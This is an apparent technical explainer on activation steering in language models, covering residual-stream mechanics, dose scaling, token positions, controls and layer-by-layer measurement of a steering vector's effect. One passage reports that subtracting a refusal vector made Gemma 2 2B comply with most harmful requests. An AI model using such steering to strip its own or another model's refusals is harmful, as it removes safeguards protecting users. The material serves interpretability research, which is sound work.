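# Measuring where a steering vector acts, layer by layer

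## What a steering vector changes inside a language model

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording its prompt. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A suitable vector makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, or answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Other vectors shift tone, persona or the style of reasoning. In the simplest case, the researcher adds the vector at one of the several dozen steps, or layers, of the model's computation, and everything after that layer can change as a result. Researchers record these changes layer by layer, as the vector's per-layer footprint, to find out how steering works and sometimes to argue about where in the network a behaviour resides.

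### The parts of the model

These models are transformers. They work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position in a text they produce a probability for every possible next token. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. A stack of layers, also called blocks (96 in GPT-3), then modifies that vector.

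Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this stack in terms that steering research has since borrowed. Each layer holds two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and neither one overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. In the notation of Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, lightly simplified, one layer takes the residual stream from x to z in two steps:

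y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

z = y + MLP(Norm(y))

Attention is the only sublayer that moves information between token positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel, each with two separable parts. The QK (query-key) path determines which positions a head reads from. The head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to and including it, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The OV (output-value) path determines what the head copies from those positions. The head computes a value vector from each position, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. A steering vector could in principle act through either path, by shifting the weights toward different tokens or by leaving the weights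 unchanged and altering what the head copies.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Because of the nonlinearity, the MLP's output for the residual stream plus a steering vector is not the sum of its outputs for each alone, so the effect of adding the same steering vector can vary with the text.

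Normalisation, the Norm in the equations, rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each sublayer receives it. Adding a large steering vector therefore weakens whatever else the stream contained. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and a researcher adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it. The sum has length 141, and normalisation shrinks it back, so the original content reaches the next sublayer at about 71% of its former strength.

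After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

The residual stream is a sum, so Elhage and colleagues argued that information persists in it unless a later layer actively deletes it. They also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do delete information. But their detailed analysis covered toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Their argument is a reason to expect an added vector to last in a full-sized model, but how long it lasts has to be measured.

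### Adding a vector

Additive steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h + αs

where s is the steering vector and α is a number that sets its strength and sign. The model's weights stay as they were. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vector as one more increment to the running sum of layer contributions, which later layers process just as they process any other activation. There is no separate channel for steering. By the same token, the vector does not have a fixed effect: as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, what it does to the output depends on the activation it lands on and on the computation that follows.

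The simplest way to compute s uses two words. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" and adds the difference while the model processes "I hate the world", to push the internal representation towards "I love the world". If activations had only two numbers, and "Love" gave (3, 1) and "Hate" gave (1, 2), then s would be (2, −1). Adding s to (1, 2) would give (3, 1), and subtracting s would move an activation in the opposite direction.

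A single pair of words differs in many incidental ways, so researchers usually average over many examples. A difference-in-means vector is the mean activation on one set of prompts minus the mean activation on a contrasting set, at the same layer and token position. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, built a refusal vector this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the best vector came from layer 15 at the last token before the response. When they added it at every token position, the model refused all 100 harmless test requests, and when they subtracted it, the model complied with 80% of harmful requests.

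Papers differ in what they mean by steering at a given layer. Sinii and colleagues add their vector at a layer's output, so the next layer is the first to process it. Cheng and colleagues count heads in layer 15 among the components that process a vector added at layer 15, so they must add it before that layer's sublayers. This one-layer difference matters when comparing claims about a specific layer.

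### Two tools for looking inside

Activation patching measures whether a particular activation matters for a model's output. The researcher runs the model twice under different conditions, saves an activation from the first run, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the activation carries some of the difference between the runs. The two runs usually have different prompts. Cheng and colleagues adapted the method to steering by using the same text in both runs and steering only one, so that a patch transfers only the vector's effects.

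The logit lens translates an internal vector into words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector had already reached the end of the network, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. One can apply it to an activation at any layer or to the steering vector itself. The result shows which tokens the vector would favour if no later layer changed it, but later layers often do. For one of the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues trained for Gemma, the top tokens included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", yet the vector steered refusal well because of how later components processed it.

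### Four meanings of "where"

To ask where a steering vector acts is to ask one of at least four things:

- At which layer did the experimenter inject the vector?
- Through which later layers does the resulting change in activations travel, and in what form?
- Which components turn that change into different output?
- Where does the model represent the behaviour when nobody intervenes?

The injection layer is a design decision. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports injecting at layer 40 because simple classifiers could detect the behaviour well from a range of layers around it, and because half the network still lay ahead for the vector to act on. Those are sensible reasons, but the same evidence could have supported layer 35. The vector can also come from a different layer than the one where it is injected. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, searched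 over the source and injection layers separately, and found that the text used to build the vector also matters a good deal. Vectors read at the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that already display it.

A footprint records, layer by layer, the induced shift (steered minus unsteered activation, on the same text) and the change in output. "Footprint" is only a descriptive name. Sinii and colleagues call the same measurement "steering vector persistence", while others write of propagation or a layer-wise response. The change can shrink in later layers. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied language models that generate text by refining a whole passage over many steps. Measured with classifiers trained to read the perturbed quantity, a perturbation injected at layer 6 had almost vanished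 by the final blocks, and only extreme perturbations left a lasting difference.

Activations at a layer can shift a lot just because the residual stream carries the steering vector through it, even if the layer doesn't use the vector. To find which components contribute to the steering effect, researchers have to intervene on them, usually by patching. Cheng and colleagues treated Gemma 2 2B, from the steering layer onward, as a network of 8,790 connections between sublayers. They found that about 900 of these connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect on the model's token preferences.

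The last item on the list concerns the unsteered model, which a footprint includes only as a baseline. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) describe a case in which the injection layer is not where the unsteered model holds the task. They gave a Qwen model prompts that demonstrated converting present-tense verbs to the past tense, but shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer taught the task. Adding a steering vector at block 7 restored much of the missing behaviour. If the model normally held the task at block 7, then copying in the final-token activation at that block from a prompt with correct examples should also have restored it. Doing so produced less than 2% of the gain that came from copying activations at block 7 and every later block.

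Block 7 is therefore the right place to inject the steering vector, but for this task it is a poor guide to where the model naturally represents the behaviour. The vector was also 77 times as long as the median difference between the two kinds of prompt at that block, so it is unlikely to replicate anything the model does unaided. Shih and colleagues chose this setting because steering worked strongly there, so their result shows that the two locations can differ, but not how often they do. Even one such case means that we can't infer where a behaviour is represented directly from where injection is effective.

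### Why the footprint starts at the injection layer, and how text gets around it

Within a single forward pass (one run of the model over a given text), adding a steering vector at one layer leaves the activations at every earlier layer exactly unchanged. Layer 5, for example, receives only what the embeddings and earlier layers have produced, so a vector added at layer 12 cannot affect it. This is also true of attention, because a head in layer 5 takes its keys and values from other positions at the same depth, which the vector has not changed either.

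Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, confirmed this on a small 24-layer model by injecting a vector at layer 12. The shift was zero at layers 0 and 6, and the attention weights at layers 3, 7 and 11 matched those of the unsteered run. The cosine similarity between the shift and the injected vector (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) was 0.62 at layer 12, 0.42 at layer 17 and 0.18 at layer 23. Adding the vector without further processing would give exactly 1, so the layer-12 value presumably includes some processing by that layer.

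The zeros upstream of the injection are a good test of the code, though they reveal nothing new about the model. A nonzero value there means that the vector was added at the wrong place or that the two runs processed different text. When a study injects at several layers at once, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* does at three, only the values before the earliest injection must be zero, and later values mix the effects of more than one addition.

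During generation, a steering vector added at a late layer can also change activations in earlier layers, because it can change which tokens are generated. A model generates text by running a forward pass, selecting a token, appending it to the text and running again. Suppose steering changes the first word of a reply from "Sure" to "Sorry". On the next pass, the input includes the embedding of "Sorry", so activations at that position differ from the unsteered run from the first layer onwards.

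A steering vector can also affect later tokens without changing the text. The model stores the keys and values of past tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and later tokens use them through attention. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the vertical spread of a cache edit through later layers from its horizontal spread into future tokens. The cache cannot carry the effect to layers before the injection, because its entries differ only in layers after the injection, and a later token uses each layer's entries only in that same layer. Those earlier layers can change only if the text changes.

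Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated two ways steering can affect a later choice, through the words and through the cache. They had models write short passages about two meaningless "zones", with a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states switched on during one zone's turns. They then switched the vector off and asked the model to choose a zone. When they reprocessed the finished transcript without steering, the choice still leaned in the vector's direction, so the words alone carried part of the effect. They also ran a test in which all of the text was written without steering and only the cache differed, and the choice shifted in five of the seven models they tested.

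How much of a steering vector's effect passes through the cache seems to depend on the set-up. *VERS* (2026) steered reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, and then ran 789 finished answers through the model with and without the additions. Right after a steered break, the probability of the next token changed by a median factor of 793. The probabilities of the other 99% of tokens, which the additions could affect only through the cache, hardly changed. This does not contradict Berg and Kaiser's findings, because they steered whole turns and measured a single choice between two labels, which is much more sensitive to steering than the average token of a long answer.

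Even a short injection can have lasting effects through these routes. Zhu and Zhu (2026) found in *One Token Can Be Enough*, across four models and five tasks, that steering only a short span starting at the final prompt token, and sometimes only that token, often kept much of the control gained by steering throughout. If the steered and unsteered replies are generated freely, the footprint will therefore mix the vector's effect as it passes through the layers with the effect of the changed words on later computation. Feeding both runs the same fixed text removes the second effect, but not effects that pass through the cache.

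## Setting up the comparison: dose, token positions and controls

A footprint is the difference between two runs of a model, so it depends on the experimenter's choice of the vector's length, the tokens that receive it, the text both runs process and the source of the vector. A poor choice of any of these can produce a clean trend across layers that is unrelated to how the model handles the behaviour.

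### How hard to push

The dose, meaning the length of the added vector, is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation it is added to. For example, a vector of length 10 added at right angles to an activation of length 50 has a relative dose of 20%. The sum has length 51.0 and points 11.3° away from the activation's original direction. If the activation has length 200, the relative dose is 5%, and the sum has length 200.2 and points only 2.9° away.

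Activations differ this much within a single model because the norm (length) of the residual stream grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of 3.7 over 30 layers. This is likely because normalisation makes it easier for a layer to outweigh what the stream already holds, by adding something larger, than to cancel it. If an experimenter adds the same vector at each layer in turn, its size relative to the stream shrinks with depth, which may be enough to explain a declining effect.

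In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could identify which of ten sentences had received an injected vector. They scaled every vector to length one and multiplied it by the same set of strengths at every layer. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 and fell to chance (10%) or below from layer 11 onwards. They suggest that late injections leave too few layers to turn the signal into an answer. That may well be right, and strengths of up to 20 did not restore accuracy at the late layers. But activation norms grow with depth, so the same strength is a smaller relative dose at later layers, which also predicts a decline. This design does not separate the effect of depth from that of relative dose. Scaling the vector to the typical activation norm at each layer would have separated them.

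Equal relative doses can still have different effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the steering coefficients scale with the activation norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24. The same relative dose was therefore 2.5 times as large in absolute terms at layer 24, where the model's output became incoherent. It makes sense to test several doses and report each in both absolute and relative terms.

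*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the noise floor at a relative dose of about 3.8% and uses about 15% as its working dose. By these figures, the vector in the example above would have some effect on the activation of length 50 and almost none on the one of length 200. The figures are a starting point, since they come from small samples and the right range will vary with the vector and the model.

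One can also calibrate the dose by its effect. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied answers in which a steered model breaks off and starts again. They tuned the dose for each vector separately, so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. With these doses, 7.4% of answers contained a restart. When they gave every vector the same dose, the rate never exceeded 2.7%, because that dose reduced some answers to gibberish and barely affected others. Calibrating by effect suits a study of what happens after steering takes effect, but it can't show which vectors are more effective, because it makes them equally effective by construction.

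Norms also vary between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the norm was 8% of its mean at the last prompt token and 12.5% over generated tokens, but 140% over all prompt tokens. The high figure is mainly due to the first token of the prompt, which can have an enormous norm in Llama and Qwen models. If a prompt has 99 tokens of norm 50 and a first token of norm 5,000, the mean is 99.5, so a dose of 15% of the mean is about 30% of the norm of every token but the first. Using the median, or leaving out the first token, avoids the problem. Gemma needs more care because norms in the 9-billion-parameter model varied by 53% even among last prompt tokens.

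### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Let x be an activation of length r, s a steering direction of length one, and c the cosine between them. Adding αs gives

new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

The same α therefore turns and stretches different tokens by different amounts. To bring every token to the same cosine γ, one has to solve for α token by token:

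α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

Aparin and Gaintseva used this decomposition to test which of the two changes matters. They first trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment from activations. Discarding the length never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%, so for these concepts, at least, the information is in the direction.

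Aparin and Gaintseva then steered at 75% of each model's depth. They rotated every activation until it had a fixed cosine with the steering direction, and either kept its length or multiplied that length by a constant. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model predicts ordinary text less well. The second and third columns below are calculated from the formulas, assuming an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction. The rest are their averages, with perplexity given as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

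| Target cosine | Relative dose needed | Length after plain addition | Change in task score, length kept | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | × 1.005 | +1.6 points | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 31% | × 1.05 | +6.0 points | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 58% | × 1.15 | +6.7 points | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 98% | × 1.40 | +3.5 points | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At the doses most people would use, the length of the activations made almost no difference. A relative dose of 15%, for example, corresponds to a cosine of about 0.15, near the top of the table. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that length matters for stability. But a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly broken, and steering that hard also lost about half of the task gain.

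An activation's length still affects the footprint. Normalisation removes the length from the next sublayer's input but not from the residual stream, where a longer activation makes everything that later layers add relatively smaller. Two interventions with the same angle can therefore have different footprints in later layers.

### Small doses and thresholds

Doubling a small dose may not double its effect. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in small steps, measuring how far the model's final activation moved from its starting value. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then flattened out again. They call the flat zones stable regions. When the prompts differed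 only in a near-equivalent last word, such as "mist" and "dust", the change was close to linear. Over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and it was absent in untrained models. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

A steering vector usually doesn't point towards another prompt's activation, so the nearest jump could be at quite a different distance, and the path might not cross one at all. Some later results look smooth. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of reasoning questions rose gradually with steering strength and began to fall at the highest setting. This doesn't rule out thresholds, because accuracy is averaged over many questions. If each question flips at its own dose, the average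 will be smooth even though each question's curve has a step.

The curve also depends on which tokens the experimenter tracks. In the theoretical analysis of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), tokens outside the target concept start to lose probability while tokens within it are still gaining.

If the dose is below the threshold, the activations shift at every layer after the injection, but the output doesn't change. A slightly larger dose would change the answer, so this result doesn't show that the later layers make no use of the vector. Near the threshold, the vector changes the answer for some prompts and not others, so an average over prompts describes neither group. Plotting a few prompts individually at several doses reveals both problems.

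### Which tokens, and which text

Adding the vector only at the last prompt token produces the simplest effect, because earlier tokens are unchanged and any shift at that position comes from the vector passing up through the layers. With the vector added at every prompt token, attention heads at the last token also attend to steered positions, so the shift there combines both contributions. Adding it at every generated token is closest to how people use steering, but effects then accumulate in the cache from one token to the next. Ye and colleagues steered every generated token and left the prompt unsteered.

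The token position where one measures the footprint matters just as much. In one experiment, Hahami and colleagues added a vector at layer 2 to the tokens of a single sentence in the middle of the prompt. The final token was unchanged at layer 2, because the vector was not added to it. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention from the final token to the altered sentence more than to any other sentence. Someone measuring only the final token would conclude that the footprint starts at layer 3 rather than layer 2.

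Beyond the first generated token, the experimenter also has to choose a text. Teacher forcing feeds both runs the same fixed text, which keeps differences in wording out of the footprint, but the choice of text still affects it. If the text is the unsteered model's answer, the steered model processes words it might never have generated, and its activations partly reflect that mismatch. The same mismatch affects the unsteered model if the text is the steered model's answer. Measuring the footprint on both texts takes little extra compute, and if the two footprints differ a lot, part of what they contain comes from the text.

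### Answers that recover

A measurement at the first generated token, or on fixed text, also misses how the model responds to steering later in its answer. McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 questions that asked for explanations, and steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. They took their directions from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations down into many features, each with its own direction. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. Although the vector was active throughout, the model began with standing, sitting and lying, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sound explanation of probability.

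This happened in 3.8% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, counting only restarts that improved on the first attempt. The rate was below 1% for the smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate, 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

Much of the recovery seems to come from the text. McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of steered answers to the same model without steering, and it corrected itself more often (7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3%) and more successfully. The off-topic words are therefore enough to trigger a restart, but they don't fully explain how the model then stays on topic while it is still being steered. On a relevance scale, steered continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after the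 model's own correction. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the vector, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

An answer that will recover and one that won't could have the same footprint at the first token. Teacher forcing fixes the words, so it can't show whether an answer would recover. The 3.8% rate is low enough that most single-token results will still hold, but it counts only explicit restarts and misses answers that return to the topic without one. A reasonable precaution is to generate some answers freely alongside the fixed-text runs and check whether the behaviour is still present at the end.

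### Where the vector comes from

Ye and colleagues got much better steering from vectors read at the end of a prompt than from vectors averaged over finished answers. They think the useful signal lies in states where the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than in states where the behaviour is already in the text.

To test this, they used tasks that are complete once the answer appears, such as giving the antonym of a word. Vectors read just before the answer steered reliably, but vectors averaged over text containing the answer were much weaker. In a second test, they took vectors averaged over prompts together with their answers, which had worked fairly well, and removed the component along the "about to produce" direction. Success fell from 52% to 31% in Gemma, from 53% to 33% in Qwen and from 23% to 15% in Llama. These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths,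 so they show how well a vector can work at the best setting found, not at a single setting chosen in advance.

An activation read at the end of a prompt encodes the chat format, the question and the half-finished sentence as well as the behaviour. Ye and colleagues compared such activations with matched ones from prompts that kept the final question and sentence opening but left out the instructions and examples calling for the behaviour. The average cosine between the two was 0.82 in Qwen, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama. A vector made by averaging only the original activations is therefore largely generic, and much of its footprint would be too. Subtracting the matched activations removes this shared part. In Gemma, the success rate was 29% with the plain average, 60% after subtracting activations from ordinary contrasting prompts, as a difference-in-means vector does, and 86% after subtracting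 the matched activations.

An experimenter comparing layers can compute a new vector for each layer or reuse one vector at all of them. Reusing one vector makes the results easier to interpret because only the depth of the injection changes, not its direction. However, that vector may suit the layer it came from better than the others.

### Controls

Each control keeps most of the experiment unchanged and tests whether something less interesting than the steering vector could have produced the same result. Control vectors should have the same length as the steering vector and be added at the same layer and token positions.

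| Control | Alternative explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Zero dose, run through the steering code | Random variation between runs, or a fault in the code |
| Random direction | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Orthogonal direction in which real activations vary a lot | Any push along a direction the model commonly uses has the effect |
| Vector for another task, built the same way | The effect comes from something the method leaves in every vector, such as the prompt format |
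| Same vector, unrelated question | The vector shifts the output measure whatever the question |

When the text is fixed and the computation is deterministic, the zero-dose run should match the unsteered run exactly. If answers are sampled, the two runs will differ, and a real effect has to exceed that noise level.

A random direction in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the steering vector, so it is already almost orthogonal. An orthogonal control therefore improves on a random one only if the experimenter picks a direction with some structure. Aparin and Gaintseva kept each activation's length and its cosine with the steering direction fixed, and rotated the remainder by about 11°. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% for random directions and by 32% to 43% for the directions along which activations vary most. They tried only two directions of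 each kind, but the gap suggests that outperforming a random vector is a fairly easy test to pass.

Random directions can also change a model's output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that, at a single early layer, small changes spread over thousands of ordinary directions altered the next-token probabilities as much as completely scrambling the four dimensions most closely tied to the prediction. A single random vector is therefore not an adequate control. A steering vector that was no better than random would have a 1 in 20 chance of outperforming 19 random ones.

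Adding vectors of equal length can also rotate an activation by different angles. Suppose the activation has length 50 and both vectors have length 10. If the steering vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the activation, adding it rotates the activation by 8.9° and increases its length to 55.7. Adding a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to the activation, rotates it by 11.3° and increases its length only to 51.0. Vectors made by plain averaging are the most likely to have this problem because they contain much of what all activations share. Reporting the angle and final length for both vectors makes the mismatch visible.

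A vector for another task is the strictest control vector because it shares the steering vector's prompt format, source layer and construction. The two tasks have to measure different things, though. Two of the four datasets in Aparin and Gaintseva's study measure sentiment, so a vector from one would be a poor control for the other.

Hahami and colleagues showed why the last control in the table is needed. They injected vectors into Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. At layer 0 and the highest strength, its answers appeared to be 97.3% accurate. They then repeated the injections but asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" rose by 3.22 logits on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts, and the two increases correlated at 0.999 across 40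 combinations of layer and strength. The vectors had made the model more inclined to answer "yes" whichever question it was asked. The task with ten sentences avoids this problem because a general inclination towards "yes" does not favour any one sentence.

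## Measuring the change in activations at each layer

Once the experimenter has settled the dose, tokens, text and controls, measuring how the activations change is a matter of subtraction. Call h(m) the residual stream at the output of layer m, at one token of one text. If the experimenter adds αs at the output of layer i, the induced shift at a reading layer m is

Δ(m) = steered h(m) − unsteered h(m)

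Let a(k) and b(k) be the outputs of layer k's attention and MLP sublayers. The residual stream is a running sum, so in either run

h(m) = h(i) + a(i+1) + b(i+1) + … + a(m) + b(m)

Subtracting the unsteered equation from the steered one gives, at any token that received the vector,

Δ(m) = αs + Δa(i+1) + Δb(i+1) + … + Δa(m) + Δb(m)

where Δa(k) and Δb(k) are the changes in those sublayers' outputs. This equation is exact at any dose. Its first term is the injected vector at full length, whichever reading layer one picks. Later layers can't remove that term, although they can add something that offsets it.

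At a token that did not receive the vector, the first term is missing, so attention has to bring in the whole shift from other positions. This happened at the final token in Hahami and colleagues' ten-sentence experiment.

### From two runs to a footprint

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a fixed text without steering. Save the residual stream at the output of every layer, and the output of every attention and MLP sublayer.
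2. Run it on the same text with steering and save the same quantities.
3. Subtract the first set from the second, token by token and layer by layer.
4. Check that the shift is zero before the injection layer, equals αs at that layer on steered tokens, and matches the sum above at every later layer.
5. Compute each summary token by token, then average over tokens and texts.

The fourth step can fail because of rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers near 100 are rounded to the nearest 0.5. Adding 0.1 to a coordinate of 100 therefore leaves it unchanged, so part of a small steering vector can disappear before any layer processes it. Running the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this.

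The order of operations in the fifth step matters too. If two tokens have shifts of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the average length is 3 but the average shift is zero. Similarly, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares two steering directions by computing their cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines, because both directions rotate with depth and averaging each one over layers first would destroy the relationship between them.

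### What the summaries can hide

A shift has thousands of coordinates, so researchers summarize it with a few numbers. The same shift can look very different depending on which numbers they choose. For example, suppose a toy model has two coordinates, the experimenter injects s = (2, 0), and the shifts at the next two layers are (2, 1) and (1, 3).

| | Injection layer | One layer later | Two layers later |
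|---|---|---|---|
| Length of unsteered activation | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Induced shift | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Change in this layer's own output | none | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Length of shift | 2 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Length relative to unsteered activation | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| Cosine with s | 1 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Component along s | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The shift gets 58% longer, but relative to the activation it shrinks by more than half, and its cosine with s drops to 0.32. The injected vector, (2, 0), is still fully present, because the shift (1, 3) is the sum of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The low cosine therefore doesn't mean that the vector has mostly gone.

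The last row helps explain the falling cosine. One layer after the injection, the component along s is still 2, so the cosine fell only because the layer added something at right angles to s. The next layer added more in that same direction and also added −1 along s, which offset half of the vector. Without that −1, the cosine would still have fallen to 0.55. The falling cosines in Zhao's 24-layer model could come from layers adding something at right angles to the steering vector, from layers offsetting the vector, or from both.

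The shift's relative length is a better guide than its absolute length to what the next sublayer receives after normalisation, but it tends to fall with depth as the unsteered stream grows. Neither length measures whether later layers respond to the shift's direction, and a small shift in a direction they respond to strongly can matter more than a large shift in another direction.

Consistency across tokens is the average cosine between each token's shift and the mean shift over all tokens. Steering guarantees some consistency, because every steered token received the same vector. If each shift consists of a shared part of length S and a token-specific part of length U at right angles to it, then

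consistency = S / √(S² + U²)

A consistency of 0.8 means that the token-specific part is three quarters as long as the shared part. At 0.3, it is 3.2 times as long. A consistency of 0.3 could therefore arise even if the later layers' responses at different tokens had nothing in common, provided those responses left the steering vector intact. Small samples also inflate the consistency, because each token contributes to the mean it is compared with. For 100 unrelated shifts of equal length, the consistency would be about 0.1.

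The last common summary is the cosine between the shift and a steering vector made for the reading layer. It tests whether a vector injected early turns into the vector one would have injected later. The cosine measures the share of the shift that points along the later vector, and this share can be small even when the shift's component along that vector is large.

### How far a vector's direction persists

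Sinii and colleagues used the last two summaries to study vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained a separate vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to math problems and keeping the model's weights fixed. Vectors at many different layers improved accuracy by similar amounts. One possible explanation was that an early layer's vector turns into a "virtual" version of a later layer's vector as it propagates through the model, and then works in the same way.

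The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama3.1-8B-It (32 layers). In Qwen, the shifts one layer after the injection were very consistent across tokens, with values of at least 0.8 for every injection layer. Consistency then declined with depth but never fell below 0.29. For a vector injected at layer 0, it fell from 0.96 at the next layer to 0.31 at layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. The shifts in Llama were less consistent. Consistency one layer after the injection was sometimes as low as 0.74, and for a layer-0 vector it fell to a low of 0.24 at layer 11 before rising to 0.57 at the last layer.

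The injected vector alone could account for the consistency floor of about 0.3. The recovery in the late layers is more informative, because the injected vector is a constant term and can't make the shifts more alike as depth increases. Those layers must either add something that is similar across tokens or cancel some of what differs.

The shifts aligned poorly with later layers' own vectors. In Qwen, the shift from a layer-7 vector had a cosine of 0.48 with the layer-8 vector, 0.16 with the layer-15 vector and 0.03 with the layer-25 vector, the last of which is not far above the level for random directions. Even one layer after the injection, the cosine was only 0.17 to 0.68, depending on the injection layer.

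Sinii and colleagues compared the mean shifts that different injection layers produce at the final layer of Qwen. The mean shift from a last-layer vector had a cosine of only around 0.21 with the others. The others all had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, and formed two looser clusters, one for injections at layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. Vectors injected at very different depths therefore bias the final activation in similar ways on average. The mean leaves out the token-specific part of the shift, which for a layer-0 vector is about 1.4 times as long as the shared part, given its consistency of 0.57.

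### Does each layer have its own mechanism?

Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms. Their results are evidence against the hypothesis that a steering vector added at an early layer has turned into a later layer's own steering vector by the time it reaches that layer. The results support the conclusion about different mechanisms less strongly, for several reasons.

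Low alignment is expected in any case. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steering directions built in the same way for the same property had an absolute cosine of about 0.5 when their layers were two apart. When the layers were eight apart, the cosine was close to the level for random directions in all four models. An early vector that travels up the residual stream unchanged will therefore be almost orthogonal to the vectors made for much later layers. The cosine would be high only if the early vector gained a large component along those later vectors.

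The cosine also doesn't show how much of the later vector is present in the shift. In Qwen, the shift from a layer-5 vector had a cosine of 0.13 with the layer-14 vector. If the layer-14 vector had length 1 and the shift had length 8, the shift's component along the layer-14 vector would be 1.04, slightly more than that vector's full length. With a shift of length 1, the component would be only 0.13. Sinii and colleagues compared directions but not lengths, so their figures are consistent with both cases.

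Vectors pointing in quite different directions can also have the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) describes hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that produce very similar behaviour in one model. Sinii and colleagues checked whether this could explain their result. At layers 14 and 15 of a model, they trained two more vectors to be orthogonal to the original and to each other. Neither matched the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. So this task did not have many equally good orthogonal directions at these layers.

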